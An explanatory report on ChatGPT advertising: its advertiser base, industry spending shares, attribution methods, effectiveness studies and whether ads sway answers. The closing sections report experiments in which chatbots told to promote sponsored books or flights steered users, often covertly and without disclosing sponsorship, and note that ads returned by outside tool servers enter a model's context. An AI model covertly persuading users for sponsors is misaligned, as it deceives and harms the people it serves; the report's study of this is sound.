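If 19,000 of the 20,000 advertisers in late August were small businesses spending $25 a day each, together they would have spent about $173 million a year, or 17% of the $1 billion run rate. If only a third of them had ads running on a given day, the share would have been about 6%. OpenAI could reasonably have called either figure material. Many small firms probably spent more than $25 a day, so the true share could have been well above 17%.

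The later figures are consistent with many small accounts. If all 100,000 advertisers had still been buying when the run rate reached $2 billion, they would have been spending an average of $20,000 a year each, or about $55 a day. A small shop could afford that, but an advertiser's spending can differ widely from the average, and some airlines and banks could spend $20,000 in an afternoon.

Small businesses can matter to OpenAI even if their share of revenue is modest. Axios pointed out that a self-serve platform takes expertise and money to build but can then reach far more advertisers. OpenAI doesn't need a salesperson to call each small business, so an account that spends $25 a day can still be worth having.

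### From boots to banks

Only OpenAI can see what each industry spends. The most detailed estimates come from Sensor Tower, and PPC Land reported those for the United States in September.

| Industry | Share of US ad spending, April | Share, August |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping and retail | 37% | 21% |
| Software | 13% | 16% |
| Financial services | 2% | 13% |
| Travel | 5% | 11% |
| Health and wellness | 1% | 5% |
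| Everything else | 42% | 34% |

Retail was still the largest category in August, but its lead was much smaller than in April. Financial services had grown the most. In April, Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, was the only financial company among the 100 biggest spenders. By August, financial companies held four of the top ten places. Sensor Tower didn't name them, so they could be banks, insurers or payment companies.

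Retailers almost certainly spent more in August than in April, even though their share fell. Their spending would have dropped only if total American spending had grown by less than 76% over that period, and OpenAI's ad revenue, most of it probably American, grew far faster than that. Financial companies increased their spending much faster than retailers did. PPC Land's headline says that financial companies' spending tripled, but the figures in the article imply a much bigger rise, because their share alone grew more than sixfold while the total was also growing.

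PPC Land suggests that financial companies were willing to test ChatGPT ads because a new customer can be worth a lot to them. They may also have waited for better tools to track results, which arrived from the spring onward. OpenAI's July revision of its rules on financial and health ads probably helped, since a bank's lawyers would have had trouble approving a campaign before then. Health and wellness, which the revision also covered, gained share as well.

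Well-known companies were spending heavily on ChatGPT ads by the summer. Sensor Tower's top ten advertisers for July included Booking Holdings, Expedia, Home Depot, Intuit, L.L. Bean and Quince, according to EMARKETER. Nearly a fifth of the advertisers Sensor Tower saw that month were new to ChatGPT.

Other samples show a different mix. Adthena put retail at 39% of ChatGPT ads this summer. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* found that business software led with 21.7% of impressions, while insurance and financial services had 9.2%. Seer, a marketing agency, sampled only about 51,000 impressions in the industries it tracks. Both firms counted ads or impressions rather than spending. An insurer that pays $20 a click can outspend a shoe shop that pays $2, even if far fewer people see its ads.

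### What Sensor Tower can miss

Sensor Tower recruits adults who let it record the ads they see, then uses its own statistical models to estimate ad spending nationwide. It doesn't have access to advertisers' bills. Its early ChatGPT counts covered only Americans using the Android app, which left out iPhones and desktop computers. By August it was also counting ads on desktop.

A panel like this can easily miss small advertisers. Suppose that one in every 20,000 users belonged to the panel, and the boot shop spent $25 a day for a week at $3 a click. With a click-through rate of 0.5%, the shop would buy about 11,700 impressions, and the whole panel together would see an average of 0.6 of them. More likely than not, no panel member would see the ad. The panel size is invented, but the problem affects any sample that is small compared with ChatGPT's audience.

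The published counts suggest that Sensor Tower misses most advertisers. It found just over 820 in the United States in July and about 1,200 in August. Adthena found 7,378 worldwide in one week of July, and the United States accounted for 60.1% of them, or roughly 4,400. A monthly count should be higher than a weekly one, but Sensor Tower's July count is less than a fifth of Adthena's U.S. count.

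Sensor Tower's own numbers are also hard to reconcile. The company identified 1,419 brands from February 10 to May 24, but only about 300 advertisers in April. Some of the difference may come from companies that own several brands, such as Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, Priceline and Kayak.

Missing small firms affects estimates of spending less than counts of advertisers, because large companies account for more of the money. It could still distort the industry mix: if local shops and tradespeople are a large part of OpenAI's "material share", Sensor Tower's percentages give too much weight to industries dominated by big brands. Sensor Tower warns that its figures may not be accurate for any particular app or advertiser, and offers them as a guide to trends. The rise of financial services is probably too large to be sampling error alone, but a change of a few points, such as software's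 rise from 13% to 16%, might not be real.

Sensor Tower's industry figures cover only the United States, and there is much less evidence for other countries. Adthena's July count implies that about 40% of advertisers were outside the United States, but it doesn't show how much they spent. Gosby (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads hits US$1 billion run rate in under 200 days* that thousands of brands had signed on in Australia and New Zealand by the end of August. Local advertisers included the insurer Budget Direct, the online retailer Kogan, Virgin Australia and the accounting software company Xero. Some of their industries are also among the biggest spenders in the United States, but a list of prominent customers doesn't show how much each industry spends.

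## Do the ads work for advertisers?

ChatGPT ads have paid off for some advertisers, but on average online shops have earned much less from them than from Google search ads. The largest independent study found that a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in 89 cents of revenue in the United States, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. There is very little good evidence on how many of the sales would have happened without the ads.

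### How OpenAI traces a sale to an ad

Suppose the Scottish walker clicks the boot shop's ad on Monday, looks at some boots and leaves. On Thursday they come back and buy a pair for $180. To count this as a conversion, OpenAI has to connect Thursday's purchase with Monday's click.

OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains how OpenAI links a purchase to an ad click. When the walker clicks the ad, OpenAI adds a code called oppref to the end of the shop's web address. The shop has installed OpenAI's pixel, a short program that runs in visitors' browsers. The pixel saves the code in a cookie, a small file the browser keeps for that website. On Thursday, the pixel sends OpenAI a record of the $180 purchase and the saved code, which OpenAI matches to the click. This fits the encrypted codes Buchodi found attached to ChatGPT ads.

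The pixel can miss a sale if the walker clears their cookies or uses a browser that blocks tracking, so the shop can also report purchases from its own server through OpenAI's Conversions API. If the pixel and the server both report the walker's order, the two reports should have the same ID so that OpenAI counts the order only once.

When the code is missing, OpenAI can look for a match using customer details such as an email address, which the pixel scrambles before sending. OpenAI may also estimate some conversions from patterns in those it observed. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window* pointed out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of an advertiser's total might be estimated.

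OpenAI counts a sale only if it happens within a set window after the click. The marketing agency Top Growth Marketing lists windows of 7, 14 and 30 days. If the walker had bought the boots ten days after clicking, OpenAI would have counted the sale under a 14-day window but not a 7-day one. A longer window counts more slow buyers, but also more people who would have come back without the ad.

Since August, some advertisers have also been able to see how many people bought something within a day of being shown an ad they didn't click. According to OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel*, these "view-through" conversions appear separately and don't affect the main total, bidding or bills. This is sensible because many people who are shown an ad and later buy something never noticed the ad.

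The first advertisers had none of these tools. OpenAI announced the pixel and the Conversions API on May 5, almost three months after the first ads, and said better measurement had been one of the most common requests. In March, Perloff reported in *OpenAI's First Advertisers Can't Prove ChatGPT Ads Work* that two agency executives could not show that the ads had produced measurable business results for their clients.

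### OpenAI's success stories

OpenAI gave two examples of good results when it announced the $1 billion run rate. An online retailer had made three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, and a technology partner had reported that more than 80% of the traffic from ChatGPT ads came from new customers.

The first figure is a return on ad spend (ROAS), the sales attributed to ads divided by the cost of the ads. A ROAS of 3 would be good for many shops, but it would not triple their money. If the boot shop pays its supplier $108 for each $180 pair, it keeps 40% of the price. If it spent $300 on ads and made $900 of sales from them, it would have $360 left after paying the supplier and $60 after also paying for the ads. At a ROAS of 2.5, it would break even.

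OpenAI had about 20,000 advertisers when it picked this retailer. If only one in a thousand had done as well, OpenAI would still have had 20 success stories to choose from, even if nearly all the others lost money. OpenAI didn't name the retailer or say how much it spent, so the result could also have come from a small campaign with a few large orders.

The 80% figure measures traffic, so it doesn't show that the new visitors bought anything. OpenAI also didn't say what share of visitors from other ads were new. The figure is still mildly encouraging, since people who have never dealt with a shop are less likely to have bought from it without seeing an ad.

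OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline* gives more detail about one customer. Stream, which sells chat and video tools to app developers, compared ChatGPT ads with other channels from June 5 to August 5, spending about $10,000 on each test group. It reported a return on ad spend (ROAS) of about 2 for ChatGPT, or roughly $20,000, which a software company could earn from a handful of contracts. More than 70% of its ChatGPT clicks became website visits, compared with less than 10% on the other channels. A rate below 10% suggests many accidental clicks or faulty tracking, and either would make those channels a weak comparison.

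Other companies have reported favorable results with even less detail. DoubleVerify said that Weight Watchers' cost of acquiring a customer was 15.3% below a benchmark, but Rijo (2026), in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*, questioned whether the methods behind such early results would be disclosed. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*, reported that the ads produce over 1% of finance conversions for the owner of BestMoney, a site that compares financial products. That percentage is a useful measure of how much business the ads bring in, but it doesn't show whether they were worth their cost.

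Typical results would be more useful than any of these examples, but OpenAI says it doesn't yet have performance benchmarks across advertisers, industries or campaign types.

### Advertisers' own tests

Days before the $1 billion announcement, several agencies complained publicly about poor results. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* collected their comments, many from LinkedIn. In September, Search Engine Journal's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don’t Know What ‘Good’ Looks* gathered a more varied set of tests. The agencies Grow My Ads and Workshop Digital published their own results in LeClear (2026), *Should You Advertise on ChatGPT?*, and Workshop Digital's *ChatGPT Ads*.

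| Advertiser or agency | Spending | Average CPC | CTR | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostinger | Nearly $70,000 | Not given | Not given | Some purchases, return unclear |
| Common Thread Collective, for an online retailer | $9,620 | $4.41 | 0.94% | $19,000 to $38,000 in attributed sales |
| Floyd Blaikie, for a business-to-business campaign | About C$7,000 | $9.29 | 0.7% | 5 of 146 identified organizations were a good fit |
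| Grow My Ads | $1,000 | $13 | Not given | No conversions from 92 clicks |
| Choice OMG | $415 | About $7 | 0.6% | No buyers from 60 clicks |
| Workshop Digital | Not given | Not given | About 1% | No qualified leads from about 700 clicks |
| Cleverly | Not given | Not given | Not given | No conversions from 57 clicks |

The retailer advised by Common Thread Collective had the best result. It sells expensive products and increased its budget from $7 a day to more than $1,000 a day in about a month. Search Engine Journal reports a return on ad spend (ROAS) of 3.3 to 6.8, depending on how the agency attributed sales. But the retailer made $19,000 to $38,000 in sales on $9,620 of ads, which is a ROAS of 2.0 to 3.9. The reported range would match spending of about $5,700, so the agency may have calculated it over a shorter period.

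The smallest tests are weak evidence that the ads don't work. If 1% of visitors normally bought something, an advertiser would have a 55% chance of getting no sales from 60 clicks. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for Workshop Digital's result, because at the same rate the chance of getting nothing from 700 clicks is less than 0.1%. But a qualified lead for a marketing agency is much rarer than a sale of boots, so 1% may be too high a rate to expect.

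Several of the disappointed advertisers sold to other businesses. LeClear suggested that most serious professionals have paid ChatGPT plans without ads, which would leave these advertisers with the wrong audience. Blaikie's test is consistent with this, since only about 3% of the organizations her team could identify were the kind of customer she was targeting. Stream, which also sells to businesses, did better with ads about specific programming problems. Hostinger, a web hosting company, also found that ads for specific uses worked better than broad messages.

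Peter Jaffray, who ran Choice OMG's campaign in June, thought OpenAI's targeting wasn't ready. OpenAI introduced the pixel and custom audiences in May and began rolling out conversion optimization on June 5. MediaPost supported Jaffray's view with a ChatGPT search result that wrongly dated all three to August.

Complaints are no more representative than success stories. People with a surprising or annoying result have more reason to write about it on LinkedIn, and an advertiser with a profitable campaign may not want its competitors to know.

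### Clicks that don't become visits

Some advertisers also doubted OpenAI's figures. Nicholas Verity, Cleverly's chief executive, paused a campaign after OpenAI reported 57 clicks but Google Analytics, a common tool for counting website visitors, showed fewer than 20 visits. He suspected that OpenAI's numbers were unreliable or that it had counted the same user more than once.

Clicks may also go missing for innocent reasons, because Google Analytics may not record people who leave before the page loads, block tracking or refuse consent. Stream lost almost 30% of its ChatGPT clicks between the ad and the website, and OpenAI presented that as a good result. But Verity lost two-thirds, which is a much larger share.

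Daniel Johnson, who runs an agency for startups, also found mismatches, "not always in the same direction". One known cause is that OpenAI sends automated programs to check the pages that ads link to. OpenAI warns that other companies' analytics may count these programs as paid visitors, which can make Google's number too high. OpenAI doesn't charge advertisers for these visits.

Conversions can also go unrecorded. In August, the owner of a small software business wrote in Successful Software's *My experience buying ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the pixel showed no conversions and they didn't know why, so they relied on Google Analytics instead. A business in this position can still count its sales, but OpenAI's system has no record of the buyers, so it can't learn to find similar customers.

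### How click-through rates compare

Similarweb put the average click-through rate at 0.68%, with the top quarter at 1% and the best brands at 1.57%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data*. Similarweb compared this with about 0.35% for display ads, the banners and boxes on ordinary websites. Jaffray thought ChatGPT behaved more like a display channel than like search, where he usually got about 2%. Verity's campaign got a lower click-through rate on ChatGPT than on Google and Meta.

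For an advertiser that pays by the click, it matters more how much the people who do click will spend.

### The largest study of shops' sales

Maximilian Kaiser, from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, studied this with Christian Schulze, from the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, using Google Analytics data from online shops. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes their working paper, which is dated October 2026 and still under review. The data run from June 29, 2025, to August 22, 2026, and the sales comparison covers 102 shops that advertised in ChatGPT.

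| Source of US visits | Conversion rate | Revenue per visit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads | 0.37% | $0.89 |
| Google search ads | 1.17% | $2.45 |

Dividing revenue per visit by the conversion rate gives an average order of about $241 for ChatGPT ads and $209 for Google. Buyers who came from ChatGPT ads therefore spent at least as much per order as those who came from Google, but there were far fewer of them.

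The comparison looks worse once it includes the price of a click. The largest publicly known account in the data paid $1.72 per click. At 89 cents of revenue per visit, a shop paying that price would get back about half of what it spent on ads (a return on ad spend, or ROAS, of 0.52), before subtracting the cost of the goods. At $3 per click, the low end of OpenAI's recommended starting bids, it would get back 30%.

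Kaiser and Schulze calculated that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents to give the same return as a Google search ad. This implies that the shops paid about 72 cents for a Google click. If a shop paid $2 for a Google click, a ChatGPT click would be worth 73 cents by the same calculation. Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads* that the return per dollar is an estimate. Revenue per visit is more reliable because it comes from the shops' own sales data.

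von Hoffman (2026), in *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's*, reports that 82% of the 102 advertisers recorded no purchases at all from their ChatGPT ads. That sounds damning, but many of them may have had few visitors. At a conversion rate of 0.37%, a shop with 100 visits from ChatGPT ads would have a 69% chance of selling nothing.

The study also has limits that probably make ChatGPT ads look less effective than they are. Revenue per visit generally leaves out purchases by people who click an ad, leave and return later by another route. The Scottish walker's boots, for example, might not count because they were bought on a second visit. This may affect ChatGPT more than Google if ChatGPT's users are earlier in deciding what to buy. Google's figure may also include purchases by people who searched for a shop by name, clicked its ad and would have found the shop anyway.

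The results also cover only online shops and end in late August. Software, financial and travel companies, which together accounted for about 40% of American spending on ChatGPT ads that month, may do better or worse. OpenAI began offering conversion-optimized bidding only 11 weeks before the data ended, so later campaigns may find more buyers.

### Would the customers have bought anyway?

Suppose a shop spends $100 on ads, and OpenAI attributes $300 of sales to them. The shop's return on ad spend (ROAS) is 3. But if half of those sales would have happened without the ads, the ads caused only $150 of sales, and the incremental return is 1.5.

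Crediting ads with sales they didn't cause can make a loss look like a profit. If a shop spends $100 on ads, credits them with $300 of sales and keeps 40% of each sale, it appears to make $20. But if the ads caused only $150 of those sales, the shop keeps $60 from them and loses $40.

Attribution can also make ads look less effective than they are. Someone might see the boot shop's ad without clicking it, search for the shop on Google two days later and buy a pair. OpenAI would not count that sale, and Google might count it as its own.

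A shop can measure the effect of its ads by withholding them from some people and comparing sales. BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* recommends doing this by region, which it says became possible with location targeting in May 2026. BlueAlpha sells measurement services, but the method is standard. Suppose the boot shop divides the country into two halves that each normally buy $10,000 of boots a week, and spends $100 on ads in one of them. If sales there rise to $10,150 and stay at $10,000 in the other half, the ads caused $150 of sales. That is a 1.5% increase, and a small shop's sales can easily change by more than that from week to week for other reasons, so it would need a much larger campaign, or a very long one, to be confident in the result.

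There seems to be no test of this kind for ChatGPT ads with a published design and results. INCRMNTAL's *OpenAI Ads Work. Here's the First Proof* comes closest, with 30 days of results from several advertisers. INCRMNTAL gives each channel an index for the cost of causing one additional customer action, so a lower number is better.

| Channel | Cost index |
|---|---|
| Social media | 42 |
| Apple's search ads | 51 |
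| ChatGPT | 91 |
| Bing | 96 |
| Google | 101 |

By this measure, ChatGPT ads were about 10% cheaper than Google's, although their attributed cost per conversion was $142.68, compared with $38.76 for search ads. But they were more than twice as expensive as social media ads, the category that would include Meta.

INCRMNTAL, which sells this kind of measurement, doesn't describe a control group or give a margin of error. The advertisers spent $1 million on ChatGPT and $27 million on Google, and the company calls the ChatGPT sample tiny. Its article also seems to mix up two measures. The $142.68 is the cost of an early step such as a sign-up or an app install, but the article explains ChatGPT's good score by saying that these users were more likely to take a valuable step later. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how many of them would have come without the ads.

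Kaiser and Schulze used a control group to study a different question, how ads affected shops' free visits from ordinary links in ChatGPT's answers. They compared countries that had ads with the European Union, which had none until two days after their data ended. Everything-PR's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that these visits fell by 5.9% in the first 13 weeks after ads launched. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 12.6% to a rise of 1.2%, so the true effect could be zero. Adjusting for ChatGPT's faster growth in North America increased the estimated fall to between 7.2% and 8.4%.

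If the fall in free visits is real, it matters to advertisers because free visits are much more likely than paid ones to lead to a purchase. Before the ads arrived, 2.21% of free visits did, about six times the rate for paid visits. A shop that lost 60 of its 1,000 free visits would lose about 1.3 sales. At the paid conversion rate, it would need to buy around 360 clicks to replace them.

### Are advertisers coming back?

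Much of the early spending came from experimental budgets, but nobody has published the exact share. In May, Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* called ChatGPT ads a "test-and-learn exercise" and reported that advertisers were still deciding which budget to use. Johnson, the startup consultant, advised treating any spending as a "research budget" until OpenAI's reporting became trustworthy.

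Some advertisers were willing to accept poor returns to start early. In AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026), Robert Tadros, who runs the agency Impressive, compared the situation to Google's early days and said "the upside is in being first, not being efficient". An advertiser that thinks this way can keep buying ads for some time without making money from them.

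In the first months, many advertisers couldn't spend what they had promised. *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves, the doubts it created* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that one had used only $2,500 of a $250,000 commitment after four weeks. It says this brought in 200 "clients", probably a slip for "clicks". At the launch price of $60 per thousand impressions, $2,500 would buy about 42,000 impressions, and 200 clicks would be a normal click-through rate of 0.48%. The Keyword reported that a fault in Ads Manager also kept some advertisers from seeing their results.

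OpenAI has not published a renewal rate. Among the advertisers with public results, Verity stopped buying the ads, Stream planned to continue, and Common Thread Collective's client spent more. Overall revenue doesn't show whether advertisers stay, because new ones can replace those who leave.

The growth figures suggest that advertisers are doing more than running small trials. OpenAI gained about 80,000 advertisers between late August and October 21, or roughly 1,600 a day. A $2 billion run rate is about $5.5 million a day. If all of that came from new advertisers who tried the ads once and left, each would have had to spend about $3,500. Most published small tests cost far less. Either many advertisers are continuing to buy, or some large companies are running very expensive tests.

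## Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?

There is no public evidence that an advertiser has ever changed one of ChatGPT's answers, and outsiders' observations mostly fit OpenAI's claim that it keeps ads and answers separate. But nobody has published a test that could detect a small influence, and even a small one could matter. In an experiment with another chatbot, instructing it to promote certain books more than doubled the share of people who chose them, and most of those people didn't notice the promotion.

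### What OpenAI promises

In January, OpenAI stated its principle of answer independence: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It added that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you" and that ads are always separate and clearly labeled. When OpenAI began testing ads in February, it listed "independent and unbiased" answers among the things that would never change.

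Suppose the Scottish walker asks ChatGPT which boots to buy. The promise could fail in three ways:

- The boot shop pays OpenAI, and ChatGPT recommends its boots.
- ChatGPT sees the shop's ad while writing and leans toward those boots, although nobody asked it to.
- OpenAI gradually trains ChatGPT to have conversations that sell. ChatGPT might bring up equipment when the walker only wanted a route, without favoring any particular shop.

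OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers plainly rules out paid recommendations, and it also rules out accidental influence by an ad. It is less clear whether the promise covers training that gradually shifts answers toward whatever brings in ad revenue, because OpenAI could still truthfully say that no ad had influenced an answer. Its commitment to helpfulness should prevent such training, but there are many ways to measure helpfulness, and on some of them a conversation would score higher if it ended in a purchase. In August OpenAI used slightly broader wording, writing that "advertising", rather than "ads", does not influence the answers.

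Companies can also try to influence ChatGPT's answers without paying OpenAI, by writing web pages that AI models are likely to find and cite. This practice is known as generative engine optimization. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists it among the ways that commercial influence can reach an answer without an ad. OpenAI's promise about ads doesn't cover it.

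### How separate are the ads?

OpenAI keeps its ads system, including the orchestrator that Osmundson describes, separate from the model that writes the answers. By default, the model can't see the ads. The ads system uses information from the conversation to find a relevant ad, but OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers depends on no information passing from the ads system back to the model.

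The "Ask ChatGPT" button is a deliberate exception. If the walker chooses to use it, ChatGPT reads the shop's description of the boots before it replies.

Ads that OpenAI doesn't sell can also reach ChatGPT through outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data. Some of these servers return ads along with their results, and a model that uses one reads the ads as part of the material for its answer. Keeping OpenAI's own ads system separate from ChatGPT's answers would not block these ads.

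An ad can influence a model that reads it, even when the ad is clearly labeled. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 AI models on 33 cases written by physicians. The models chose a given drug in 35% of responses without an ad and in 47.6% with an ad for that drug, although nobody had paid for a recommendation.

ChatGPT's ads don't work this way, and OpenAI also keeps them out of conversations about a user's own sensitive health conditions. The result is still a good reason to care about keeping ads separate from the model that writes the answers. If OpenAI let that model see the ads, perhaps to help it avoid repeating them, its answers might become somewhat biased without anyone intending it.

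### What outsiders can check

Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, compared the 12,974 ads in SE Ranking's July sample with the answers above them. ChatGPT mentioned the advertiser in 4.44% of those answers and cited its website as a source in 3.63%. In only 12 cases, it cited the exact page that the ad linked to.

If advertisers were routinely buying recommendations, these numbers would be much higher. Poor matching between ads and questions explains little of why they are so low. About one ad in seven was no closer to the user's question than a randomly chosen ad would have been, but even if all the mentions came from answers shown with the other ads, ChatGPT would have named the advertiser in only 5.2% of those answers.

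The data can't rule out a smaller effect, because Deda doesn't report how often ChatGPT names the same companies when their ads are absent. Booking.com had 62.57% of the travel ads, but ChatGPT would surely mention it in some travel answers without them. Comparing all the answers with and without Booking.com's ads wouldn't show whether the ads caused the mentions, because OpenAI matches ads to conversations, and a question about hotels is more likely to produce both the ad and the mention.

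Researchers could run a better audit by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers in sessions with an ad to those in sessions without one. This is possible because, as Deda notes, the same question can produce an ad in one session and none in the next. But it would take many answers, especially if the effect is small. Suppose ChatGPT recommends the boot shop in 20% of answers without an ad. If the ad doubled that to 40%, researchers would need about 80 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the ad raised it only to 22%, they would need about 6,500 of each.

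ChatGPT's answers vary a good deal for reasons other than ads. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of 1,536 chatbot responses to questions about products, found that the recommended products often changed when researchers repeated a request. It also compared the ChatGPT app with OpenAI's API, which programmers use to access its models. For the same question, the two shared an average of only 12% of their source websites. The API is easier to test automatically, but researchers can't assume that ordinary users get the same advice from the app.

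That audit also suggests why a bias would matter. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini, and a stated preference is more persuasive than a list of options.

No published audit seems to have compared ChatGPT's answers with and without ads. Emma Lurie and three colleagues came close to having the data for this comparison. They held more than 127,000 conversations through 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They found the ads "clearly separated" from the text of the responses. But they were studying who sees ads and what the ads are for. Three of them returned to that subject in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

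Kaiser and Schulze's study of online shops compared countries with and without ads and found a possible fall in unpaid visits from ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have linked to shops less often, but people may simply have clicked an ad instead of a link.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would miss gradual changes in training, since users with and without ads may be getting answers from the same model. Researchers could compare answers over several years, but OpenAI constantly changes its models for other reasons, which would make the effect of advertising hard to isolate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users can't audit ChatGPT for subtle favoritism without access to its training data or fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a model's behavior. That is too pessimistic about paid recommendations, which would show up in a large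 enough sample of answers, but it is right about gradual changes in training. To find those, an auditor would have to work inside OpenAI and check whether ad revenue affects how teams train models or choose between versions.

### Experiments with chatbots that sell

Researchers have also tested chatbots that promote products in their own answers, which OpenAI has promised ChatGPT won't do. None of these experiments used ChatGPT's ads, but they show what that promise protects users from.

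*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study, found that telling models to work ads into their replies lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. A chatbot can therefore include ads in its answers with little loss in quality, so users are less likely to detect the ads by noticing worse answers.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran the most informative experiment on people, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

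| How the system promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that actually were, averaged over all participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of the people in the 61.2% group reported noticing bias.

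What the model wrote had a large effect, while talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Much of the writing was negative. The model added caveats about the other books or described them in a few flat words, which a reader watching only for praise would have missed. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The group without them took part in January and the group with them in February, just after Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials. If the commercials made people more suspicious of ads in chatbots, the warning and labels had even less effect than the table suggests.

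Participants didn't seem to mind which book they had ended up with. When Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. But the books were free and the sponsored ones were no worse than the others, so readers lost very little by being steered toward them.

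*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants that had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The instructions suggested favoring the sponsor but left the model free to decide. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to customers who seemed well off 64.1% of the time, and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time.

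In another part of the test, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases. Wu and colleagues used simulated requests, so they didn't measure whether real travelers would buy what the models recommended. AI companies have since released newer models, which may behave better or worse.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the work on 12 models and found a similar tendency. It also found that a short request of about 30 tokens (word fragments), such as one for a neutral comparison table, largely removed the steering. A careful shopper could make a habit of this, but most people in the book experiment would have had no reason to think of it, since they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

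These results matter more for Sponsored Agents, the labeled chats with a business that OpenAI began testing in September. The boot shop has an obvious reason to make its agent persuasive, and the book experiment suggests that a label may not make it much less so. Unlike the book readers, though, the walker would have clicked an ad to reach the agent, so they should know which business it represents.

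### Could OpenAI's incentives change the answers?

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who spent two years helping OpenAI shape how it built and priced its models, resigned on February 9, the day the ad test began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that she didn't consider ads wrong in themselves, since models are expensive to run.

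An OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she didn't trust the company to keep its promises. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes her calling users' chats an "archive of human candor". People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and she warned that advertising based on these chats could manipulate them.

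The concern that ads could influence answers predates chatbots. In an early paper, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* quotes the passage and points out that Google now gets most of its revenue from ads.

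OpenAI could break the promise without anyone intending to. Suppose a team tests two versions of ChatGPT. One gives the walker a complete route, and the other gives the same route and then asks what boots they have, which keeps the conversation going. If 500 million people who can see ads each sent one more message a week, a quarter of the replies had an ad, and OpenAI earned $20 per thousand impressions, the extra messages would bring in $2.5 million a week, or $130 million a year, before the cost of answering them. Users might even prefer the version with the question. The team could choose it for that reason without ever discussing ads, but a company that earned money from such choices would probably make more of them.

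OpenAI has two main replies. The first is that it doesn't depend on ads. In August it described advertising as one pillar of its business, alongside consumer subscriptions, products for companies and the API. Ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, equal to less than 4% of OpenAI's annualized second-quarter sales, so it could afford to turn down some ad revenue. But OpenAI was also telling investors to expect $100 billion from ads in 2030, so this reply will get weaker if its plans succeed.

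The other reply is that biased answers would damage users' trust. OpenAI says it puts "user trust and user experience over revenue", and it has a sound commercial reason to do so. OpenAI originally projected ad revenue of $2 per free user for 2026. If biased answers raised that by 10%, it would gain 20 cents from each of 760 million people, or $152 million. It would lose as much if about 630,000 people canceled their $240-a-year Plus subscriptions, which is less than 2% of the 40 million subscribers it had in late 2025. At the $15 per free user it projected for 2030, it would take 4.75 million cancellations, or about 12%, to offset the gain. Losing trust would still be expensive, but OpenAI would have more to gain from biasing answers.

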